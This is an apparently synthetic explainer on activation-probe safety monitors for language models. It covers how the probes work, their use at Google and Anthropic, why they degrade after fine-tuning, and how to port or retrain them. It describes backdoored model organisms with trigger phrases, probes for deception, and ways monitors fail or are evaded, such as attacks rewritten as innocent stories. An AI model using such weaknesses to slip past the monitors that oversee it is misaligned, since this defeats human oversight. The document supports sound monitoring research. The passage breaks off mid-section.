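# When to port an activation monitor to a successor model and when to retrain it

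## Activation monitors and what a new model does to them

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It raises an alarm when the activations match a pattern associated with something its owner wants to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Google and Anthropic both run such monitors on their commercial models. Each monitor is trained on a particular model, and developers replace their models often. After each replacement, the owner can keep using the monitor unchanged, train a new one, or port the old one by working out how the two models' activations correspond. Training a new monitor takes little compute when the owner has correct labels for the new model, so porting the old one needs a justification.

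### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector of numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a 100-token prompt yields 8,000 activations. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in advance, but for many properties of a text, the activations of texts with the property lie mostly on one side of a flat boundary and those of other texts lie mostly on the other, so a very simple classifier can usually tell them apart.

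A classifier of this sort is a probe. The linear kind consists of a direction $w$, which is a vector as long as the activation $h$, and an offset $b$. It turns an activation into a score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

To compute $s$, the probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $w$, adds up the products, and then adds $b$. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a diagnostic for how well each layer of a network separates the classes. Probes were later used as alarms, which also need a threshold $\tau$. The monitor fires whenever $s > \tau$. The probe and threshold together make up the activation monitor, and either can stop working properly on a new model.

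To find $w$ and $b$, the owner gathers texts with known labels, such as 1 for a request for attack code and 0 for an ordinary programming question. The owner runs them through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the 1s score high and the 0s score low. Each text has one activation per token at that layer, so the owner must also choose how to pool them. Common choices are the mean over all tokens, the last token, the highest-scoring stretch, and a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.

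An accurate probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that whether the model uses the property is a separate, causal question. The probe may even have learned to detect something else that occurs alongside the property in the training texts.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

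Suppose a probe scores ten prompts, five harmful and five harmless.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Harmless | 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

With the threshold at 0, the monitor flags four of the five harmful prompts, so its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 40%. The monitor's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

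AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table contains 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompts at 5 and 4 each score above all five harmless ones, those at 2 and 1 each score above four, and the one at −2 scores above three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

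A monitor with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic, and a false-positive rate of 1% on a million harmless prompts means 10,000 false alarms, so the owner mostly cares about recall at very low false-positive rates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) considered ordinary AUROC unreliable for this purpose and used a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. AUROC also doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. If a new model added 3.5 to every score in the table, the AUROC would stay at 0.84, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold of 0 would triple to 60%.

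### Why developers run probes beside text classifiers

The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation as text and judges it. This is expensive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the system. A probe avoids most of this cost because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed while answering. In their tests on detecting attempts to extract information about biological weapons, linear probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

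McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Their paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reports that the probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a separate classifier. Their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, needs 2 × 8,192 operations per token, or about 16,000. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 16 billion, which is just under a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the compute used for training and assumes that the monitored model is running anyway.

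The probes performed well on conversations quite unlike their synthetic training data, with a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models on the same task. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, followed by a classifier that uses more compute. They also found that a single word could change their probe's output. The probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they deleted "emergency".

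The fullest account of a deployment is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes built to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The team trained them on activations from the layer halfway through the model, using 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled. To choose the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. With the same weighting, their selected probe had an error of 2.64% on test data, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the classification itself, at more than 10,000 times the cost. The error bars are wide, so the two error rates can only be called comparable. Passing fewer than one prompt in ten from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought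 the error below that of either classifier alone. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The selected probe puts each activation through a small neural network and then looks for the most suspicious short window of tokens. On attacks buried in very long prompts, it missed 3%, while a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99%. On attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, the selected probe still missed 42%, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. A change in the texts can therefore make a monitor fail even when the underlying model stays the same, so an owner who tests a monitor on a new model has to separate failures caused by the texts from failures caused by the new model.

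Anthropic also uses activation probes. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first runs a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The probe's score determines which exchanges go to a second stage, where a small external classifier contributes to the verdict. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for its earlier classifiers. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic added six probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6, and Fortune (2026) described the company's probes as a way to flag potential misuse while Claude is still generating its response.

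The other, less settled reason to use probes is that they have access to the model's internal state. A model might hold a deceptive intention that leaves no trace in its text, and only a monitor on the activations could detect it. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether any safety-critical states of this kind exist. *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides some indirect evidence that activations supply information text classifiers miss. In its experiments, the errors of a probe and an external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers.

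A drawback of activation monitors is that they depend on the geometry of one particular version of one model, as Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Text classifiers avoid this problem because they take text as input, and every future model will produce text.

### How a new model breaks the monitor

The successor is the model that replaces the one the owner trained the monitor on. It may be a fine-tune (the old model after further training), a new release, or a new architecture. The more it differs from the old model, the more can go wrong with the monitor.

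An activation monitor cannot run on a new model whose activations have a different width. A probe for Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, but the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, have 5,376 numbers, so the product $w \cdot h$ is undefined. A difference in depth is a milder problem, but it leaves unclear which layer to read. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80. The same relative depth in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, would be layer 24, but the two models may not perform the same processing there.

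Two models can also agree in width and depth and still differ in basis, meaning how each one lays out information across the numbers in its activations. If they started training from different random weights, the seventeenth number in one has no particular connection with the seventeenth number in the other. In an idealised case, every activation of the successor is a rotated copy of the old one, $h' = Rh$. A two-dimensional probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ scores a harmful text at $(2, 0)$ as 2 and a harmless one at $(-2, 0)$ as −2. If $R$ rotates everything by 90 degrees, the texts move to $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, and the old probe gives both of them 0, so its AUROC falls to chance. The information is still there, because the rotated probe $Rw = (0, 1)$ scores the texts 2 and −2 again. Carrying a probe from one model to another depends on real models differing in something like this recoverable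 way. They often seem to after a fine-tune. Duan found that the signal usually survives the update but moves away from the direction that the old probe reads.

The successor may also differ in what it represents, which a rotation can't correct. It may distinguish between things that the old model represented as the same, or produce the same behaviour through a different internal process. It may also lack the behaviour entirely. For example, if the old model was trained to write insecure code whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase and the successor wasn't, the successor has no corresponding state for a probe to detect. A probe ported through a transformation between the two models will still give every text an ordinary-looking score.

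### What the owner can do

One more term is necessary here, because some monitors do not come from ordinary models. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour, such as the trigger phrase above, so that they can study it. For behaviour that is rare or absent in normal use, an organism may be the only source of positive examples. With that in hand, the owner of a monitor has five choices:

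- Keep the frozen monitor, which means applying the old one to the successor without any change. This needs activations of the same width and enough labelled test cases to check that the monitor still works.
- Port the old probe, through a transformation that requires no labels from the successor. This needs activations from both models on the same texts.
- Retrain by replay: run stored labelled texts through the successor and fit a new probe to the activations. This needs the texts, and labels that stay true when a different model reads them.
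- Retrain on the successor's own behaviour. This needs fresh examples of the behaviour and trusted labels, whose correctness does not depend on the successor's honesty or on a judge it could mislead.
- Rebuild the model organism in the successor and train a probe there. This needs the original training data and method, access to the successor's weights, and the computation for another round of fine-tuning.

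Retraining takes little time or money, so it is hard to improve on. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single A100 GPU to train their probes from stored activations, and storing all their datasets and activations cost less than $10 a month. Training a plain linear probe on a few thousand stored activations takes minutes. Labels can also be easy to get when the monitored property belongs to the text. For example, Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had written to a specification of permitted and forbidden content. The owner of a monitor like the one for Gemini could run the old prompts through the successor and have a new probe the same day.

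When labelled activations from the successor exist, a new probe takes minutes to train, so porting the old one probably adds little. A ported probe inherits the old probe's mistakes, and the transformation adds its own errors. The case for porting therefore depends on situations where the owner cannot get labelled activations from the successor or cannot trust the labels. For example, the behaviour may have appeared only in an older model organism that nobody has rebuilt, or the successor may be able to mislead whoever labels its outputs.

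## Does the old monitor still work on the successor?

After a model update, the easiest thing the owner can do is run the frozen monitor on the successor and compare its AUROC with the old value. This takes a set of labelled test texts and one pass of those texts through the successor. If the monitor still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, the owner doesn't need to port or retrain it, though the threshold may have to change. In 2026, several researchers ran this test on updates that leave a model's architecture unchanged. Their results range from no loss to a fall almost to chance.

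### Quantization rarely breaks a probe, fine-tuning often does

Duan ran a large test of this kind on two small open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model had four monitors. Three were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations (the last on synthetic prompts). The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, was trained to separate the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, a benchmark in which both kinds contain the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process. Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training. Its linear probes read the activation at the prompt's last token, and Duan trained five probes at each of six layers.

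Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained one adapter for following instructions, one for safety and one for rewriting texts without personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh was a QLoRA adapter, trained for safety on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe is one cell. Three of the quantized formats existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells.

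A drop of at least 0.05 in AUROC counted as large, and an AUROC below 0.70 counted as an operational failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
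| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between the two kinds of update is expected, because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour and fine-tuning is meant to change it. The gap persists when the cutoff for a large drop is set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, with rates of large drops below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every LoRA variant. Separate and merged adapters fail in nearly the same cells, so the cause is the change in weights, not the way the model is served. Three independently trained safety adapters produced median changes within 0.024 of one another, so a single bad training run is unlikely to explain the result.

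The property being monitored matters almost as much as the update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the privacy cells, 36% of the harmfulness cells, 21% of the high-stakes cells and 8% of the refusal cells. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly retrained how the model handles personal information, which may explain some of the privacy drops. Duan also suggests that privacy, as a narrow, surface-level property, occupies directions that fine-tuning easily displaces.

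Part of the spread comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. The median refusal probe started at 0.993 and the median privacy probe at 0.848. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, a 0.05 drop in AUROC means losing about 35% of the distance between the two classes for the refusal probe, but only about 19% for the privacy probe. Comparing 57% with 8% therefore exaggerates the difference, though privacy probes are still the most fragile when measured by distance. Their median AUROC loss of 0.089 corresponds to roughly 30% of the distance, against 8% for refusal probes.

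The same compression hides losses that an owner would care about. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUROC at the median, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because the test sets contained at most about 150 harmless texts, so 1% is at most one or two texts. Measuring recall at low false-positive rates takes thousands of harmless test texts, which are usually easy to find.

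Duan also tested whether an owner could predict the damage before running the successor. The predictor used the kind of update, the monitor and layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. On a family of updates absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of group averages. On a model absent from its training data, it barely beat the best table (0.67 against 0.64). That is to be expected with only two models to learn from, but an owner with a different model would face the same limitation. The predictor could help someone with hundreds of monitors decide which to check first, but an owner with three or four may as well test them all.

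### Drift and loss of the signal

A frozen probe can fail because of drift, where the successor still encodes the property but in a direction that the old probe detects poorly. It can also fail because of loss, where the successor no longer encodes the property in a form that a linear probe can detect. The owner can tell the two apart by training a new probe on the successor. Suppose a privacy probe's AUROC was 0.85 on the old model and is 0.76 on the successor. If a new probe at the same layer reaches 0.85, the signal has drifted. If the new probe also reaches only 0.76, the signal has weakened at that layer, and porting the old probe won't restore it.

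Duan made this comparison in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. Drift therefore accounted for almost all of the loss after these fine-tunes.

Longer training can degrade a monitor more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the activations corrected about half of that drift. Correcting all of it also required some stretching or shearing, confined to between 16 and 64 dimensions. The paper also describes a separate failure in which newly trained probes lost accuracy too, so the information itself was gone from the activations.

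*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) offers a reason why fine-tuning usually leaves the signal in place. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of recurring features. Dictionaries trained on base models (before any chat training) reconstructed the chat models' activations about as well as the base models' own, but the individual features fired on different texts. Some base-model features came to fire on harmful instructions in the chat model, where they helped produce refusals. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features. If so, an old probe's direction would still be meaningful in the successor, though it might now respond to different texts.

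### Duan's repair ladder

Duan counted a probe as stale if it had a large drop or an AUROC below 0.70. For stale probes, Duan tried repairs in order of increasing effort: no change, realignment, score recalibration, a small classifier fitted on a few labels, and full retraining. Each cell got the first repair that worked.

Realignment needs no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, and fitted a map $A$ from the updated model's activation for each prompt to the old model's. If $\phi'(x)$ is the updated model's activation for a text $x$, the old probe $h$ then gives the text the score $h(A\phi'(x))$. For each model, update and layer, Duan used the same map for all four monitors, since the fitting does not depend on what the probe detects.

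Duan applied the ladder to 216 cells. The probe was not stale in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111, so no cell needed a more demanding option.

That perfect record is partly due to a lenient definition of success. A repair counted as a success if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 could therefore pass at 0.875, with half the loss remaining. Taken literally, the second condition would let it pass at 0.80 with no repair. In the main test, only about a third of the LoRA cells with a large drop had fallen below 0.70, so most stale probes would pass this way.

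The recovered AUROCs are better evidence than the count. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. These two monitors account for 78 of the 111 repairs, and the lenient criterion made no difference to them. Duan reports the best label-free result in each case, which may slightly overstate how well the method works. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the correspondence between the two models.

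It is less clear how far the result extends. Duan tested two models, of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the updates in this part of the study were small adapters. Realignment may have worked so well because the updates had not changed the activations much.

### Probes that survive distillation

The models that replace a base model have usually undergone much heavier training than fitting a small adapter. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek's larger model, R1.

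The probes separated the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest. Tsatsos always tested them on prompt types missing from their training data, and also trained a new probe on each successor for comparison. For each model, Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones. The table gives the AUROCs and the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

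| Base model | Old probe on base | Old probe on distilled | New probe on distilled | Angle | Old probe on chat | New probe on chat | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

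The old probe never lost more than 0.011, and in five of the eight cases it did slightly better on the successor than on its original model. New probes beat the old ones by 0.006 to 0.033. On a second set of prompts, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, the old probes' scores changed by −0.015 to +0.053, though they were already mediocre on the base models (0.67 to 0.84). New probes had a less consistent advantage on that set, scoring 0.06 higher than the old probe on one chat model and 0.03 lower on another.

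With only 450 XSTest prompts, these figures can't rule out small losses. The intervals for the distilled models reach down to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that they are too narrow. The evidence also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left out the available checkpoints trained only by that method because they had hardly changed from their base models.

### How a direction can rotate while the probe still works

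A turn of 30° sounds like enough to ruin a probe, and a small calculation shows why it isn't. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ widths apart. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If both classes are round clouds and the line between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction, the probe sees a distance of only $d\cos\theta$, so

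$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

If the best probe's direction turns by 30° (cosine 0.87) between models, the old probe would still reach 0.90 on a successor where the best probe reaches 0.93. It would reach 0.77 after a 60° turn and would fall to chance only at 90°.

This explains why the loss is small but not why there was often no loss at all. A two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. In the base model, the unsafe prompts centre on $(1, 0)$ and the safe ones on $(-1, 0)$, each with a spread of 1. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92. In the successor, the centres move to $(1, 0.58)$ and $(-1, -0.58)$, so the safety direction turns by 30° because the classes now also differ in the second coordinate. The first coordinate is distributed as before, so the old probe still has an AUROC of 0.92, while a new probe that uses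 both coordinates gets 0.95.

The measurements seem to fit this second picture better. New probes on the successors beat the base model's own probe in all eight cases on XSTest. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the new ones achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosine alone. Tsatsos treats this excess as exploratory because it rests on four models and does not appear consistently in the chat models.

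Distillation rotated directions by similar amounts when Tsatsos built them from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", so the rotation is not specific to safety either. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUROC. An owner who measures the angle between two models' directions without testing the monitor therefore learns very little about whether it works.

### Where in post-training the change happens

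Developers usually turn a base model into a finished one through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. Researchers can test a probe after each of these stages on OLMo-3, an open model family whose intermediate versions are public. Two anonymous submissions from October 2026 report such tests, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes both.

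*Fighting the Drift* compares frozen probes with probes refitted at each post-training stage of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between them opens after supervised fine-tuning. Label-free alignment closes much of it, but Shire and Kim report that the aligned probe can level off below the refitted one and can even fall below the frozen one. This is the main evidence against treating Duan's 111 out of 111 as the normal outcome. It also means the frozen probe should stay in the comparison after the owner has built a port, because a port that ranks texts worse than the frozen probe is useless.

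*The Base Case* trains probes on different versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then tests each probe on the other versions and on further fine-tunes of the final ones. It finds that a probe's ranking of inputs carries over, but its false-positive rate at the old threshold changes. The change is smaller when the probe was trained on a version that had already been post-trained.

Other work on the same model families also suggests that the largest change comes with supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes that detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. In the 7B version of Olmo, the base model's direction is about 44° from those of the later stages (a cosine of 0.72), while the later stages' directions are nearly identical (cosines of at least 0.998). For OLMo-2-7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across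 Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for whether a statement is true had lower error on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of the number of training labels. So a probe trained on a base model may still work on the chat version but be less accurate than one retrained on it.

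### Why the studies disagree

Duan's small adapters did more damage than DeepSeek's distillation, the opposite of what one might expect. Shire and Kim froze probes for harmful prompts and tested them on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, including the step from base to chat model and new versions such as Llama 3 to 3.1. In the 18 combinations of update and dataset that they report, no AUROC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. However, the false-positive rate at the old threshold often changed, in one case from 1% to 15%. When they trained their own LoRA adapters, the median change in AUROC was −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's study.

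Some of the disagreement comes from the data and layers each study used. Tsatsos used XSTest, which is also the source of Duan's refusal monitor, the most stable of Duan's four monitors. Duan's rates cover six layers, good and bad, while Tsatsos's study and Shire and Kim's each chose the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

The position in the text may matter more. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins to answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, and Shire and Kim averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds, with some qualifications, that base-model probes keep working after post-training at positions inside a text but work less well at the position where the answer is formed. Shire and Kim's results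 fit this finding. From the OLMo-2 base model to its supervised version, AUROC changed by +0.003 when they averaged over all the tokens and by −0.048 when they used the last position. They also chose the layer again when they switched, so position may not be the whole cause.

Shire and Kim call the difference between their LoRA results and earlier ones unexplained, and they cite work by Bakker and Louizos in which LoRA fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 5 to 10 points on XSTest itself. If possible, an owner should probably average over several tokens and choose the layer carefully. No published result predicts how a particular fine-tune will affect a particular monitor, so the owner still has to run the test.

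### What the test can decide

For a successor with the same architecture, the owner needs the old probe's AUROC on the old model, its AUROC on the successor without retraining, and ideally the AUROC of a new probe trained on the successor. If the old probe scores about as well as before and the new one is hardly better, the owner can keep the old probe and check the threshold next. If the old probe's score has dropped but the new one's is as high as the original, the signal has drifted. The owner can use the new probe, or realign the old one if the labels are good enough to test with but too few to train on. If both probes score lower than the original, the owner should look at other layers or other kinds of monitor.

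The number of test texts limits how small a drop in AUROC can be detected. With 150 texts in each class, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a drop of 0.03 could be noise. Scoring the same texts on both models reduces the error in the measured drop, because a text that was hard for the probe on the old model will often be hard on the successor.

The test also requires labelled positive examples whose labels still hold for the successor. A request for attack code is a positive example whichever model reads it. But if the monitor targets a behaviour that only an old model organism showed, a low score on the successor could mean either that the probe has failed or that the behaviour is absent. In that case, the owner can still check a label-free map. Duan's maps did not depend on the monitor, so the owner can use the map to realign a different probe at the same layer, one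 whose property does have labels, and see whether that probe recovers. Success makes the map more credible but doesn't guarantee that it preserves the direction the original monitor uses.

If the successor's activations have a different width, the old probe can't run on them. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. Duan considers only updates that keep the architecture, so that each layer in the old model corresponds to the same layer in the new one. If only the number of layers changes, the owner can still test the old probe, but a bad result could come from reading the wrong layer.

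If the two models have the same width and depth, the test also quickly shows whether they share a basis. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.975. Such a small drop would be very unlikely if the newer model had been trained from scratch.

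## Retraining as the default: which labels carry over and how many are needed

When the old monitor has lost accuracy on the successor or cannot run on it, the owner has to choose between retraining and porting. Duan recommends trying a label-free repair first and retraining only the monitors that are still stale. That order suits an owner with hundreds of monitors that can share one map, but someone with a few monitors and a stock of labelled texts can retrain straight away.

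Porting a probe between unrelated models can lose considerable accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) ported probes for truthfulness and sentiment between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The ported probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, a share known as retention. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, that retention gives the ported probe an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91. Retraining should therefore produce a more accurate probe if the owner has enough good labels. Whether the owner has them depends mostly on what the labels describe.

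### Labels for texts, for conduct and for built-in states

Text labels describe what a text contains, such as a request for attack code or somebody's home address. They stay correct whichever model processes the text, so the owner can run the old training set through the successor and keep every label. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o with such labels. Experts had labelled 2,610 passages by hand for categories such as harassment and violence, and the same labels would also work for the next snapshot.

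Conduct labels describe what the model did, for example that it refused, made a mistake or lied, so they hold only for the model whose behaviour they record. To train a probe for wrong answers, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each factual question from the snapshot they were probing. They had a language model mark the answers against a key, and kept only the questions that the snapshot got right all five times or wrong all five times. A successor may well know some of the facts that the old snapshot always got wrong, so whoever retrains the probe would have to sample and mark the successor's own answers.

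Honesty labels take even more work, because whether a response is a lie depends on what that particular model believed. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes and then pressures it to answer differently. The owner can still retrain a conduct monitor if the successor shows the behaviour and someone can label it without relying on the successor's own account.

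Construction labels record a hidden state that researchers know about only because they built it in. In *testing few shot coup probes*, an informal experiment posted on LessWrong, the prompt instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to end its response with a hostile phrase whenever the question contained a certain marker. The experimenter had inserted the marker and so knew which questions were positive. But a successor without that instruction would treat the marker as a meaningless string, and a probe trained on its activations would learn to detect the string. To retrain the probe, the owner must first recreate the hidden state in the successor. This is trivial when the instruction is in a prompt, but requires another round of fine-tuning when the behaviour was trained into a model organism's weights.

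| Label | Example | What the owner can reuse | Is retraining open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The prompt asks for attack code | Texts and labels | Yes, by replay |
| Conduct | The model lied | The prompts, but not the labels | Yes, after labelling the successor's own responses |
| Construction | A hidden trigger is active | The recipe for building the state | Only after rebuilding the state |

### Retraining step by step

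1. Write down the kinds of text the monitor has to deal with. Gather positive examples of each, ordinary traffic, and near misses. In the data of Kramár and colleagues, the near misses were harmless security questions, such as how a well-known breach had worked.
2. For a conduct monitor, run the prompts through the successor and label its responses. For a built-in state, recreate the state first.
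3. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, and keep related examples together. Tillman and Mossing put all the answers to a question into the same set. Kramár and colleagues took their ordinary training traffic from one Google product and their validation traffic from another, so that they would not choose the threshold on texts just like the training data.
4. Run every text through the successor and store the activations from several layers. The best depth varies. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o, while Sadeghi and Becker used a layer at about 44% in each of their models and found hardly anything better at other depths.
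5. Fit a logistic regression at each layer, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation often contains more numbers than the owner has examples, so many different directions separate the training set perfectly.
6. Use the validation set to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, and then set a threshold.
7. Compare the new probe with the frozen one, if it runs, and with a port, if the owner has built one. Include some texts unlike any in the training set.

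Plain logistic regression is a good starting point. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on 113 classification tasks, and logistic regression performed best more often than any other method. To choose the regularization penalty, they held out 20% of the examples for validation when they had more than 128. When they had 13 to 128, they split the examples into six parts and held out each part in turn, which makes fuller use of the labels.

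For more complex probes, the outcome also depends on the random seed used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes with 100 seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced their weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed. Switching from a linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points, from 6.4% to 2.5%. An owner short of time should therefore try several designs before many seeds.

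Retraining usually takes few resources unless the training set includes very long texts. When Kramár and colleagues trained on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fit in accelerator memory, and training took 22 times the resources. The resulting probe had a test error of 2.38%, only slightly below the 2.64% of their selected probe, which they had trained on short prompts alone. With a suitable probe design, an owner can therefore probably leave long texts out of the replay and keep them for testing.

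### When the successor reads transcripts it did not write

Replay works well for monitors on users' messages, because the model never generates those messages itself. Replay is less straightforward for monitors on replies. A stored conversation contains the old model's reply, and the label "harmful" remains true of it. But the owner wants to detect harmful replies that the successor generates, and the successor's activations may be different when it processes another model's reply than when it generates its own. Researchers call training data that the model did not generate off-policy, and data that it did generate on-policy.

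The LessWrong experiment compared the two. Half of its training examples were ordinary responses the model had written. The other half were ordinary responses to which the experimenter had appended the hostile phrase, so the model was processing words it had not generated. The test was to separate ordinary responses from those in which the marker had triggered the behaviour.

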